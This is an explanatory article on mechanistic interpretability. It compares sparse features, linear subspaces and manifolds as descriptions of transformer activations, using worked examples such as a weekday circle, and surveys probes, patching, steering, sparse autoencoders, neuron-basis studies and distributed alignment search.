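# Features, Subspaces and Manifolds: Three Views of Neural Network Representations

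## Activations, probes and interventions

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of calculations, and each stage produces a list of numbers called an activation. In a large language model, an activation can have thousands of entries, none of them labeled. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out what these numbers encode and how the network computes with them. Researchers in the field mainly describe activations as combinations of separate directions that switch on and off, as points in flat subspaces that hold the value of some variable, or as points on curved shapes called manifolds. All three descriptions can be correct for the same numbers, so researchers disagree partly about which is more useful for which purpose.

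### Inside a transformer

Most of this research concerns transformers, the architecture behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns each token a vector h with d entries, where d ranges from hundreds in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes two updates and adds them on. Leaving out a rescaling step, a layer does this:

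h′ = h + Attn(h), then h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

Attn is the attention module, which uses the vectors of other tokens as well as the token's own. MLP stands for multilayer perceptron, a small network that processes each token's vector separately. Because each layer adds its output to its input, the activation at any depth is the original token vector plus the outputs of all earlier layers. This sum is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel. The stream does no processing itself. Every layer reads from it through a linear map and adds its output back, and that output stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it.

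An attention module has several heads that run in parallel and add their outputs independently. For each token, a head computes weights over that token and the ones before it, takes a weighted sum of what it reads at those positions, and writes the result into the current token's vector. This moves information from one position in the text to another. Each head handles only a small part of the stream, often 64 or 128 dimensions, so two heads can write to separate subspaces without interfering.

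Rotating the whole residual stream, and every matrix that reads from or writes to it to match, would not change the model's behavior. The individual entries of the residual stream vector therefore have no special status, which is what researchers mean when they say it has no privileged basis. The hidden layer inside an MLP is different because the network applies a nonlinear function to each entry separately, which makes the individual entries (the neurons) natural things to inspect. In the residual stream, an analyst has to find the meaningful directions, planes or curves.

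### Seven weekdays in a plane

Suppose a model encodes the day of the week in two of its d dimensions, and let e₁ and e₂ be perpendicular unit vectors that span them. Number the days from Monday (k = 0) to Sunday (k = 6), and let vₖ be the vector for day k, with coordinates (cos 2πk/7, sin 2πk/7) in the plane of e₁ and e₂. The seven vectors v₀ to v₆ are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1, and the other d − 2 dimensions hold whatever else the model encodes about the token. The numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic easy, but *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling* (Tiblias, Bigoulaeva et al., 2025) found circles, lines and clusters among the time-related concepts of real language models.

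An analyst could treat the seven vectors as seven directions. The strength of "Tuesday" in an activation h is then the inner product h·v₁, which equals 1 on Tuesday, 0.62 on Monday and Wednesday, and less than zero on the other four days. With a cut-off of 0.7, each direction detects only its own day, so the analyst can label all seven detectors without noticing that the days form a cycle.

A second analyst could describe the plane instead of the individual days. Two coordinates locate any activation in it, and no day is a better choice of axis than another. A third analyst would describe the circle, on which the angle alone gives the day, and each day is 360/7, or about 51.4, degrees from the next. The vector's length can then represent how strongly the day is present. If the length can vary, circles of different sizes cover the whole plane, so the second and third analysts are describing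 the same set of activations and disagree only about which coordinates are meaningful.

The seven points alone are not enough to choose between the descriptions, but points in between might help. In a note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah suggests that if a model placed "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday, this would be some evidence for a continuous representation rather than a set of separate directions that happen to occur together. The seven detectors would still be informative at such a point, however. The midpoint of the arc scores 0.90 on both Tuesday and Wednesday, and an analyst who saw both active at once could guess that the input fell between the two days.

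### Reading an activation

The simplest measurement is projection. For a unit vector u, the inner product h·u gives the amount of h that lies along u. For a subspace spanned by perpendicular unit vectors, the projection is Ph, where P = UUᵀ and the columns of U are those vectors. If the columns are e₁ and e₂, P keeps the weekday and discards everything else in the activation.

That requires knowing where the plane is. Principal component analysis (PCA) is the standard way to look for one. The analyst collects many activations, subtracts their mean, and finds the direction along which they vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variance at right angles to it, and so on. Averaging the activations for each weekday would mostly cancel other differences between texts. PCA on these averages would then recover the plane, with half the variance on each of its two axes. It would not determine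 which axes to use, since the variance is the same in every direction within the plane.

PCA ranks directions by how much activations vary along them, but a model may well depend on something that varies little. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites a benchmark on which PCA did worse than most other methods at both detecting concepts and steering. Olah warns that when the shape is curved, the minor components may be what separates neighbouring points on the curve, even though they look like noise once the main components have produced a clean picture.

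A probe brings in labels. It is a simple model, usually a linear one, that an analyst trains to predict some property y of the input from the activation:

ŷ = g(Wh + b)

Here W and b are learned. If the property is a number, g is the identity; if it is a category, g is a softmax, which turns scores into probabilities. In the weekday example, a probe with v₀ to v₆ as the rows of W classifies every day correctly, because each day has its largest inner product with its own vector. The best linear probe for the day's *number*, from 0 to 6, explains 66% of the variance, even though the days do not lie on a line and Sunday is next to Monday. A fairly high score from a linear probe is therefore weak evidence about the shape of a representation.

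A successful probe also doesn't show that the model uses the information. Barez and colleagues point out that later layers may never read what the probe reads. In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) use the example of refusal, when a chat model declines a request. With a successful probe, a researcher can say that refusal is decodable from a layer, but not that the layer computes it.

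### Changing an activation

Researchers intervene to learn what the network uses. They edit an activation partway through a run, let the remaining layers run as normal, and compare the output with that of an unedited run.

Ablation removes something. To delete the direction u from an activation, one subtracts the projection:

h̃ = h − (h·u)u

Some researchers substitute an average value instead of zero, which keeps the edited activation closer to those the model normally produces. The effect of an ablation can depend heavily on which direction is removed. In the weekday plane, ablating e₂ makes Tuesday indistinguishable from Sunday, Wednesday from Saturday and Thursday from Friday. Ablating e₁ instead leaves seven distinct values along e₂, from which later layers could in principle still work out the day. If an ablation has no effect, it may have removed too little, or the model may hold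 a second copy of the information elsewhere.

Patching replaces an activation, or part of one, with the value it took on another input. Barez and colleagues define the effect of a patch as M(original run) − M(patched run), where M is some score of the output, such as the model's preference for the right answer over a wrong one. Patching the whole vector carries over everything the model had encoded about the other token. A narrower version swaps only the part inside a chosen subspace:

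h̃ = h − Ph + Ph*

where h* is the activation from the other input. Say the prompt is "Today is Tuesday, so tomorrow is", and h* comes from the same sentence with Friday in it. If patching the weekday plane changes the model's answer from Wednesday to Saturday, the plane carried the day for that computation. This is a more demanding test than ablation, because it predicts one particular new answer, whereas damage of almost any kind can make a model get the old one wrong.

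Steering adds a chosen vector v, scaled by a strength α:

h̃ = h + αv

Researchers often compute v as the mean activation on prompts that produce a desired behaviour minus the mean on prompts that do not. According to Barez and colleagues, such vectors reliably shift refusal, helpfulness and style, but a vector found on one set of prompts or in one model may fail on another.

Steering is also the first case where the flat and curved pictures lead to different methods. Adding the vector v₁ − v₀ to Monday gives Tuesday, but adding it to Thursday does not give Friday. The result has length 1.76, well outside the circle, and its angle falls between Wednesday and Thursday, so the day has moved backward. Rotating by 51.4 degrees moves every day to the next one. Partial steps along a straight line also leave the circle. Halfway from Monday to Thursday, the vector has length 0.22, so hardly any weekday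 signal is left. How much leaving the curve matters in a real model is an empirical question.

### Rays, lines and the word "feature"

The seven-directions description is a small-scale version of what a sparse autoencoder produces. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to rebuild activations from a few active entries in a large dictionary of directions. The dictionary usually has more entries than the activation has dimensions, based on the superposition hypothesis that models store more features than they have dimensions. Each entry is a direction, not a one-dimensional subspace, and people often cause confusion by speaking as if the two were the same.

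A one-dimensional subspace is a line through the origin. It has no preferred sign: u and −u give the same projection matrix, since (−u)(−u)ᵀ = uuᵀ. A dictionary entry has a direction, a sign and a cut-off. In the common JumpReLU design the strength z of an entry is

z = a if a > θ, and 0 otherwise, where a = w·h + b

with w, b and the threshold θ all learned, and θ not negative. When the entry is active, the autoencoder adds z times a second learned direction to its reconstruction. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, accordingly call a discrete feature a one-dimensional ray, meaning a half-line that starts at the origin. The entry also belongs to a particular dictionary, and another training run might have divided up the same activations differently. The line spanned by u depends on no such thing.

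Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025) show in *AbsTopK* that the standard sparse autoencoder designs all rule out negative strengths, so a concept with two ends, such as male–female, either takes up two dictionary entries pointing in opposite directions or loses one of its ends. Their alternative keeps the entries with the largest absolute values, whatever the sign, and they give an example of a single entry that is positive on "man" and negative on "woman". *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) similarly argues that splitting by sign doubles the dictionary space each two-way axis uses and turns one coherent direction into two units that are never active together.

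The complaint seems right for sentiment or grammatical gender. It is much weaker for weekdays, because the vector opposite Monday, −v₀, lies midway between Thursday and Friday. A single unit that represents Monday when positive and that midpoint when negative would not be useful. Whether a ray or a line is the better unit depends on whether the concept has a meaningful opposite.

The word "feature" is used even less consistently. Joshi and colleagues count four uses in the literature: a single neuron, a linear direction, a dictionary element, and a node in a circuit (a subnetwork that accounts for some behaviour). For their own argument they adopt a fifth, in which a feature is a subspace. Barez and colleagues define a feature as any geometric structure in activation space that both predicts a concept and causally affects its expression, which would include the plane and the circle as well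 as the seven rays. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) uses the word for a human-interpretable property of the input that the activations encode. The vagueness is partly deliberate. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) considered three definitions and worked with one of them, a property to which a large enough network would reliably dedicate a neuron, but warned against settling on a definition too early. The oldest sense, a single neuron, is still in use. Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) that MLP neurons form as sparse a feature basis as the entries of sparse autoencoders.

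From here on, "feature" means a direction in activation space, usually one found with a sparse dictionary, that is active on few inputs and has a strength when active. We note where an author means something broader.

### Orientation and manipulation

Researchers use these methods for orientation and manipulation. Orientation means finding out which variables a model represents, and where, before knowing what to look for. Manipulation means changing a represented variable to test a hypothesis or control the model's behavior. A probe for weekdays cannot help someone who has not yet thought of weekdays, but someone who wants to change Tuesday to Friday already has the labels and can use them. Barez and colleagues make a similar distinction, recommending sparse autoencoders for exploration and supervised methods once the concept of interest is known.

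Gurnee and colleagues assign each view a different purpose. They studied how the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku counts the characters in a line of text, and judged features "valuable for getting oriented" and the subspace "perfect for causal intervention". In their account, the manifold serves to explain how the model builds the representation and then computes with it.

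## Sparse directions as features

An activation with thousands of entries can take far too many values for anyone to study one by one. Studying activations becomes feasible if each is a sum of parts that can be studied separately. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) look for features for this reason in *Towards Monosemanticity*, because they see no other way to search the space of activations in a large model.

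### Concepts that add up

The linear representation hypothesis holds that the parts are scaled vectors:

h ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₙdₙ

Each dᵢ is a unit vector whose direction represents one concept, zᵢ is the strength of that concept in this activation, and b is a constant vector. On this account, a model represents a rude question as the sum of a "rude" vector and a "question" vector, and a ruder question has a longer "rude" vector in the same direction.

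The idea is older than transformers. In early word embeddings, which assign one vector to each word, the vector for "king" minus the vector for "man" plus the vector for "woman" is close to the vector for "queen". *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) notes that such results depend on which analogies are tested. One set of word vectors gave the right answer for 75% of the analogies in one collection but fewer than 30% in a larger one.

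The direction used to read a concept generally differs from the direction used to change it. A transformer's last layer scores each possible next token y by the inner product h·u_y, where u_y is a learned vector for that token. The model's preference for "queen" over "king" is therefore h·w, with w = u_queen − u_king, so w is a direction for reading gender. Adding a vector v to h changes that reading by w·v, and changes the reading of any other concept, with its own vector w′, by w′·v. To change gender without affecting the other concept, v must satisfy w′·v = 0. Suppose w = (1, 0) and w′ = (0.6, 0.8). Adding w would raise gender by 1 and the other concept by 0.6, while adding v = (1, −0.75) would raise gender by 1 and leave the other concept unchanged.

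Park and colleagues (2024) worked out how the reading and editing directions relate. As Lee and colleagues describe it, they split the hypothesis into three claims about a concept such as gender: the differences between paired words (king and queen, man and woman) share a subspace, a linear probe can measure the concept, and adding a vector can change it. They then proved that the three claims fit together under a suitable inner product, the causal inner product, which makes concepts that can vary independently perpendicular. In the example above, the matrix M = (wwᵀ + w′w′ᵀ)⁻¹ defines this inner product. It turns the reading direction into the editing direction, Mw = v, and makes w and w′ perpendicular, w′ᵀMw = 0.

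The theory covers only the last layer. Park and colleagues also found the predicted perpendicularity in a real model. But Lee and colleagues point to later work that weakens this evidence, because even random vectors are nearly perpendicular in a space with thousands of dimensions.

### Three features in two dimensions

A space with d dimensions has room for only d perpendicular directions. Under superposition a model stores more features than that, at the price of some interference between them. Take three features in a plane, 120 degrees apart:

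d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

The inner product of any two directions is −0.5. If a later layer reads each feature by taking an inner product and setting negative results to zero, it gets the following.

| Active features (strength 1) | Activation | Inner products with d₁, d₂, d₃ | Readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| first only | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| first and second | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
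| all three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only one feature is active, it is recovered exactly. When two are active, each is recovered at half strength, and when all three are active, they cancel out. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often features are active together. If each feature is active on 1% of inputs, independently of the others, then 99% of the inputs with any active feature have exactly one. If each is active on half of all inputs, that share falls to 43%.

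The interference is much milder in a large model. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have an inner product with a magnitude of about 0.016, so a hundred other active features of strength 1 would disturb a reading by only about 0.16.

Superposition also makes the analyst's problem harder. Since d₁ + d₂ + d₃ = 0, strengths of (1, 1, 0) and (1.5, 1.5, 0.5) give the same activation, and the activation alone doesn't show which is right. The analyst has to assume that few features are active, which favors the first.

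### Training a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder has that assumption built into its training. In the version that Bricken and colleagues used, the encoder computes the strengths and the decoder rebuilds the activation from them:

z = ReLU(W_e(h − b_d) + b_e)

ĥ = W_d z + b_d

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Each row of W_e detects one feature, and the matching column of W_d is that feature's direction d. The encoder subtracts b_d, the constant part of the activation, and the decoder adds it back. A negative entry in b_e raises the threshold for a feature to count as active, which filters out weak interference.

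Training adjusts all of these to minimize a loss, averaged over a large collection of activations:

L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₙ)

The first term penalizes poor reconstruction. The second, an L1 penalty, grows in proportion to the total strength and so drives most strengths to exactly zero. λ sets the weight of this penalty. The columns of W_d must have a fixed length, because otherwise training could lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction by halving every strength and doubling the length of every column.

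The penalty makes the autoencoder underestimate every feature's strength a little. If an activation contains one feature of true strength a, the loss is (a − z)² + λz, which is lowest at z = a − λ/2. JumpReLU designs can avoid this by penalizing the number of active entries instead.

Bricken and colleagues trained their autoencoders on 8 billion activations from the MLP of a one-layer transformer. The MLP had 512 neurons, many of them hard to interpret. One responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The autoencoders' dictionaries ranged from 512 to 131,072 entries. The team chose autoencoders, a simple method, over stronger algorithms partly because a stronger one might recover features that the model itself cannot access.

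They analyzed a dictionary of 4,096 entries most closely. Of these, 168 were never active on 100 million examples, and another 292 were active on fewer than one in a million. When the team replaced the MLP's real activations with the dictionary's reconstruction, the model kept 79% of the improvement in prediction that the MLP provides. With the largest dictionary, it kept 94.5%. These percentages measure how much the dictionary captures. They don't measure whether anyone can understand its entries, and the team found no automatic score that reliably did.

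### Testing one feature

So they examined features individually. One of them seemed to detect Arabic script, and the tests they ran on it are a good template.

To interpret a feature, analysts usually start with text that activates it. In one example, Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens that activated the feature. This share rose with activation strength, from 25% when the feature was barely active to 98% at strengths above 5. Plotting the share against strength guards against the common mistake of judging a feature or neuron only by its strongest examples, which can all be of one kind even when a mixture of things activates it more weakly.

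A feature's encoder row is also a linear probe, though one trained without labels, and an analyst can score it like one. Over 40 million tokens, the strength of the Arabic feature had a correlation of 0.74 with an automatic measure of Arabic script. Its misses included five examples of the prefix "al-", on which another Arabic feature was active. For a feature that responds to base64, a way of writing data as text, the correlation was only 0.38. Bricken and colleagues attribute this mostly to their measure, which also counted strings that a different feature handled.

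Interventions provide further evidence. Ablating the Arabic feature made the model worse at predicting Arabic text, and the only predictions it improved were of punctuation that other scripts share. The team also clamped features, holding them at a fixed high value while the model wrote, and the text matched the features' interpretations. This evidence matters because the autoencoder's training did not use the model's outputs. If the autoencoder had only found patterns in the text, there would be no reason for its features to have matching effects on what the model writes.

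The Arabic feature was an easy case, which the team picked because software can recognize the script. To judge typical features, one team member rated a sample of 162 features and neurons without knowing which were which. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant that the rater could not form a hypothesis. The sample was small, but the gap between the medians is very large.

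### From features to a prediction

To explain how a model arrives at an answer, an analyst has to know which features cause which others, not only what each feature responds to. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, explain why ordinary sparse autoencoders make this difficult. A typical feature combines many neurons, each with its own nonlinear function, so tracing the feature back through an MLP can produce an unmanageably large circuit.

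They use a transcoder instead. It resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to predict an MLP's output from the MLP's input, so it can stand in for the whole MLP. Between a feature in one transcoder and a feature in a later one there is then little except the residual stream, where contributions simply add. For two features at the same token, the direct contribution of feature s to feature t is

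A = zₛ(dₛ·wₜ)

where dₛ is the direction that s writes and wₜ is the direction that t reads. If s has strength 2 and dₛ·wₜ = 0.4, it contributes 0.8 to t. Attention heads carry contributions between tokens, and these are linear too as long as the analyst holds the attention weights at the values they had on that prompt.

An attribution graph is a map of these contributions for one prompt. It runs from the input tokens through the active features to the predicted token, with extra nodes for whatever the transcoders failed to reproduce. The analyst removes the weakest links. For "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", a graph might link a Dallas feature to a Texas feature, and then link both the Texas feature and a feature for capitals to "Austin". This would be a hypothesis about the original model, and the analyst can test it by ablating the Texas feature and checking whether "Austin"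 becomes less likely.

Because attention is held fixed, the graph cannot show why a head attended to one word and not another. *Tracing Feature Circuits* (nuppal, 2026) tries to explain this in the small model GPT-2 by training separate transcoders for the query and the key, the two vectors from which a head computes its attention weights.

### Why a network might use directions

It is a little surprising that linear methods work on such nonlinear systems. Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) argue in *Why Linear Interpretability Works* that the architecture requires it. Attention heads and the output layer read the residual stream through linear maps. Suppose such a map computes a feature's value as w·h, where h is the activation. If two texts have the same value of the feature, then w·h₁ = w·h₂, so their activations can differ only in directions perpendicular to w. Everything the map can use therefore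 lies along w, which depends on the model's weights, not on the text.

The theorem is correct, but it assumes that a linear map can already read the feature, and it doesn't show that this is true of a given concept. Saurez and colleagues also exclude information that acts through nonlinear steps, such as the choice of where an attention head attends. They derive a single direction only for features with two values, and a feature with K values may need up to K − 1 dimensions.

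Their experiment is more informative. They trained a small transformer to do division modulo 97, with a nonlinear network in place of its linear output layer. The model reached about 95% accuracy, while a linear probe on the same activations reached about 20%. So a transformer that doesn't have to produce a linearly readable answer may not do so. From some random starting points, the model arranged the numbers in a circle, and the linear probe succeeded in exactly those runs. The linearly readable solution was therefore a curve in a plane, which is much stronger evidence for linear readability than for one direction per concept.

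They also predicted that the vector for a class name should point in that class's direction. They sorted descriptions like "the country of the Eiffel Tower" into classes using only such vectors and the best single attention head. In the model LLaMA3-8B, accuracy was 84% for six kinds of animal and 52% for six emotions, where guessing would give 17%.

### How far the evidence reaches

Lee and colleagues collected the evidence for and against the hypothesis, counting as a feature any concept or relation that researchers try to measure or change. Researchers have found linear representations of sentiment, refusal, truthfulness, political perspective, and the latitude and longitude of places, in models from GPT-2 to the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA2. They have also found circles for days and months, spirals for numbers in addition, and concentric shells for token positions in one kind of recurrent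 network. Researchers found a linear map from a country to its capital but not from a company to its CEO, and they link the difference to how often the names in each pair appear together in the training data.

A linear probe can also fail because the researcher is looking for the wrong feature. One team probed a transformer trained on records of the board game Othello for whether a square held a black or a white piece, and accuracy was only 62–75%. When they probed instead for whether the piece was "mine" or "yours" from the point of view of the player to move, accuracy rose to 99%.

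That result is evidence for linear representations, but it also shows why the hypothesis is hard to refute, because a defender can always propose another version of the concept. Lee and colleagues therefore want researchers to specify the model, layer, feature and data behind every claim, and to say whether the model uses the feature or whether it can only be read out from the activations. They also note that the theory applies to the last layer, while experiments mostly find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers, a mismatch that nobody has fully explained. In one 28-layer model, probing and steering worked best at layer 15.

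### The strong feature hypothesis

Lee and colleagues credit Lewis Smith (2024) with separating a weak form of the hypothesis, that networks represent some features as directions, from a strong form, that they represent all features this way. The weak form has ample support. Smith criticizes the strong form, especially when people combine it with the assumption that every direction has a simple meaning, because together these imply that a long enough list of features would completely describe a model.

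In Anthropic's notes of July 2024, Chris Olah observed that a dictionary of 13 million features had features for some San Francisco neighborhoods, but Claude could describe individual coffee shops. He inferred that there were probably at least a hundred times as many features left to find. The inference is sound if a model needs a separate direction for each thing it can describe. A model might instead represent a coffee shop by combining features it uses for other things, in which case a larger dictionary would only list more of these combinations.

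The sparsity penalty encourages such lists. Suppose a model represents "we" as the sum of a first-person direction and a plural direction, perpendicular to each other and each with strength 1. If the dictionary has an entry for each direction, the penalty is 2λ. A single entry for "first person plural", pointing halfway between them, would have strength √2 and reduce the penalty to about 1.41λ. The dictionary can therefore end up with separate entries for "I", "we", "she" and "they", even though the model has two variables, person and number. With unlimited entries, it could have one for every example in its training data.

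One answer is that features can be useful without being the model's true computational primitives. An analyst who knows that a model treats all first-person plurals alike can check four cases instead of every sentence, much as a software tester groups inputs that should behave the same way. This is a good defense of using features for orientation, but the analyst can't use four separate entries to predict how the model will treat a new combination, as they could with the two underlying variables.

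Smith also doubts that a model needs a direction for everything it can do. A chess program may never move a knight illegally and still have no vector that represents the rule, if the rule is a by-product of many small circuits. Finding an Arabic feature also doesn't explain how the model recognizes Arabic. Attribution graphs partly address this problem, since they trace what activates a feature, but they don't help when the model has no direction for something it can do. No dictionary will find a feature in that case, so an analyst can't conclude from a missing feature that the model lacks the knowledge.

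The circles and other curves look like counterexamples to the strong form. Olah replies in the same notes that the usual definition combined two ideas, that features are one-dimensional and that they behave linearly, and that only the second is essential. On this view, linearity means that different features combine by addition and that scaling a feature's vector changes its intensity. The weekday circle can meet both conditions. A day at angle θ with intensity r is the point r(cos θ, sin θ), which adds to the rest of the activation like any other vector. Each point on the circle defines a ray that acts as an ordinary feature, so someone interested only in Tuesday can still probe for one direction. There are infinitely many such rays, and the analyst does not have to choose a particular set of them.

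Olah's definition still excludes representations that store a token's position as distance from the origin, as the concentric shells suggest, because doubling such a vector changes the position rather than the intensity. Allowing multidimensional features lets the hypothesis include circles, but the dictionary still needs several separate entries to cover one.

### Neurons without a dictionary

Sparse dictionaries became popular because individual neurons seemed unreadable. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most neurons are readable. Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and estimates that, in the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of these halves have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. Many apparent mixtures turn out to be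 generalizations. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself".

Cammarata also disputes the original evidence for superposition, which came from the image model InceptionV1. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer made sense at the time. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with no change in size or training data, 99–100% of them were easy to interpret.

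Two more studies followed in November. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, set the weakest 92.2% of expert-neuron activations in another Qwen model to zero, which raised its loss by only 2.9%. At Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, studied what neurons write to the residual stream instead of what activates them. Each neuron adds one fixed vector, multiplied by its activation. They read these vectors with the J-lens, which Anthropic computes by averaging, over many positions in text, how small changes to an activation affect later ones. One neuron was active for two seemingly unrelated things, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of a Gospel, and added "John" in both cases. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the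 time or less.

These results don't flatly contradict the median score of 0 that Bricken and colleagues gave neurons. Their model had one layer and 512 neurons, and they rated weak activations as well as strong ones. Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% figure depends on how far down one looks and on what counts as one job.

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply to Goodfire, measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep their loss from rising by more than 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number matters more than the share for someone trying to follow a computation. The measurement doesn't show whether each neuron is understandable, which inneratom-ai plans to test separately.

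If neurons are as readable as these studies suggest, there is much less reason to train dictionaries for MLPs. Neurons are already part of the model, so using them requires no extra training and introduces no reconstruction error. Arora and colleagues have built a method for tracing circuits through them. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that neurons usually detected harmful text less well than trained classifiers but steered models about as well as trained methods.

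This weakens the case for dictionaries more than the case for directions. Each neuron adds a multiple of one fixed vector, so an MLP's output is a sum of scaled directions, as the linear representation hypothesis describes. Superposition also remains, because there are far more neurons than dimensions and their vectors cannot all be perpendicular. Llama-3.1-8B, the model with the "John" neuron, has 32 layers of 14,336 neurons, and all 458,752 of them write into a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions. Attention heads, which have no neurons, write into the same stream, so an analyst who starts from a residual stream activation still needs some way to decompose it.

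## Linear subspaces that encode a variable

A sparse dictionary can split one variable across several entries. An analyst who works with subspaces instead looks for one subspace that encodes the whole variable. In the weekday example, a single plane encodes all seven days, and one projection matrix P specifies that plane.

The main advantage of a subspace is that an analyst can use it without knowing much about its internal structure. The choice of axes inside it doesn't matter. If the columns of U are one set of axes and the matrix Q rotates them, then (UQ)(UQ)ᵀ = UUᵀ, so P stays the same. The analyst also doesn't need an equation for the shape that the activations form. For example, an analyst can change Tuesday to Friday by copying everything in the plane from an input about Friday, without knowing that the days form a circle.

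Subspaces also stay the same across inputs. Huang and Hahn (2026), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, point out that a circuit built from sparse features is specific to one input, because different inputs activate different features. A circuit built from subspaces could describe the model's algorithm in general, with each subspace as a variable.

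### Exchanging a variable between inputs

Any activation splits into two perpendicular parts, h = Ph + (I − P)h, where I is the identity matrix and Ph is the part inside the subspace. Suppose an analyst wants to give a base input the value that some variable has on a source input. The new activation h′ should match the source inside the subspace and the base everywhere else:

Ph′ = Ph_source and (I − P)h′ = (I − P)h

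Adding the two parts gives the subspace patch, which is the narrower patch from earlier written as a change to h:

h′ = h + P(h_source − h)

For a one-dimensional example, let v = (0.6, 0.8, 0), which has length 1, so that P = vvᵀ. The base activation is (2, 1, 5) and the source activation is (−1, 4, 9). Their inner products with v are 2 and 2.6, so the patch adds 0.6v, or (0.36, 0.48, 0):

h′ = (2.36, 1.48, 5)

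The activation's inner product with v is now 2.6, the same as the source's. Its components perpendicular to v have not changed. The component along (0.8, −0.6, 0) is still 1, although the source's is −3.2, and the third entry is still 5.

A patch always replaces the activation's component in the subspace with one that the model produced on some input, so a patched weekday lies on the circle. However, the model may never produce that component together with the rest of the base activation.

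### Whether models keep variables apart

Patching a subspace is only useful if the model stores different variables in different subspaces. *Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that transformers tend to do this. Shai et al. generated training data from five hidden processes and merged their outputs into a single token at each step, so nothing in the data marked the processes as separate. To predict the next token, a model must track the state of every process, which takes two numbers per process. It could track the five separately, in 5 × 2 = 10 dimensions, or all combinations of their states, in 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions. When the processes are independent, both methods predict equally well.

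The transformers tracked the five processes separately. Eleven dimensions accounted for 95% of the variance in their activations, and larger models with room for all 242 dimensions gave similar results. To find the subspace for one process, Shai and colleagues varied that process, held the other four fixed and ran PCA on the activations. The dimensions of the five subspaces added up to 14, but together the subspaces spanned 12, so they overlapped a little.

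Another experiment replaced some tokens with random ones, which makes tracking each variable separately less accurate than tracking combinations. The models still began with about ten dimensions and added more only later in training. This suggests that transformers are biased toward separate subspaces. But these were small models trained on artificial data, and a language model's variables are rarely so independent. The result is a good reason to look for such subspaces in language models, but each proposed subspace needs its own evidence.

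### Finding the subspace for a known variable

If the analyst has labels, the simplest method is PCA on the class means. Once the overall mean is subtracted, the means of k classes span at most k − 1 dimensions, so seven weekdays need at most six. Another method is to train a linear probe and take the span of its weight vectors, which contains every direction the probe uses. The two subspaces can differ because the class means show how activations change with the variable, while the probe's weights also compensate for other things that vary at the same time. Neither method involves the model's output, so neither can show that the model uses the subspace.

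Distributed alignment search (DAS) does use the output. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*. The analyst first writes down a simple algorithm that the network might be following, with named intermediate variables. The search then repeats four steps:

1. Rotate the base and source activations with a matrix R, and assign k of the rotated coordinates to a variable.
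2. Copy those k coordinates from the source to the base, rotate back, and let the network finish its run.
3. Run the algorithm on the base input, but with the variable set to its value on the source input.
4. Adjust R by gradient descent so that the network's answer moves closer to the algorithm's.

The network's own weights never change. The score is the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of base–source pairs on which the patched network and the patched algorithm give the same answer. In the earlier patch from Tuesday to Friday, only "Saturday" would count as a success.

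Geiger and colleagues tested this on a network that takes four objects, w, x, y and z, and makes no errors on its task. The correct answer is "true" if both pairs match (w = x and y = z) or if neither does. A natural algorithm for the task computes whether w = x and whether y = z, then compares the two results. In the first layer, DAS found subspaces for these two variables with an IIA of up to 100%, while a search over groups of individual neurons reached only 60%. An alternative algorithm that stores the identity of w scored about 50%, no better than chance. Geiger and colleagues also failed to find the identity of w inside the subspace for w = x, so the network had stored the relation itself.

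They got a less clear result from BERT, a language model they fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence implies another. The two sentences in each example differ by one word, such as "taxi" and "car". In the ninth layer, 256 of the 768 dimensions seemed to encode whether the first word implies the second, with an IIA of 100%. But they could split this subspace into two parts, one for each word, with an IIA of up to 98%. The model had stored the two words, and later layers could work out the relation from them. A perfect score therefore shows that changing a subspace is enough to set a variable, but the subspace may also contain much other information.

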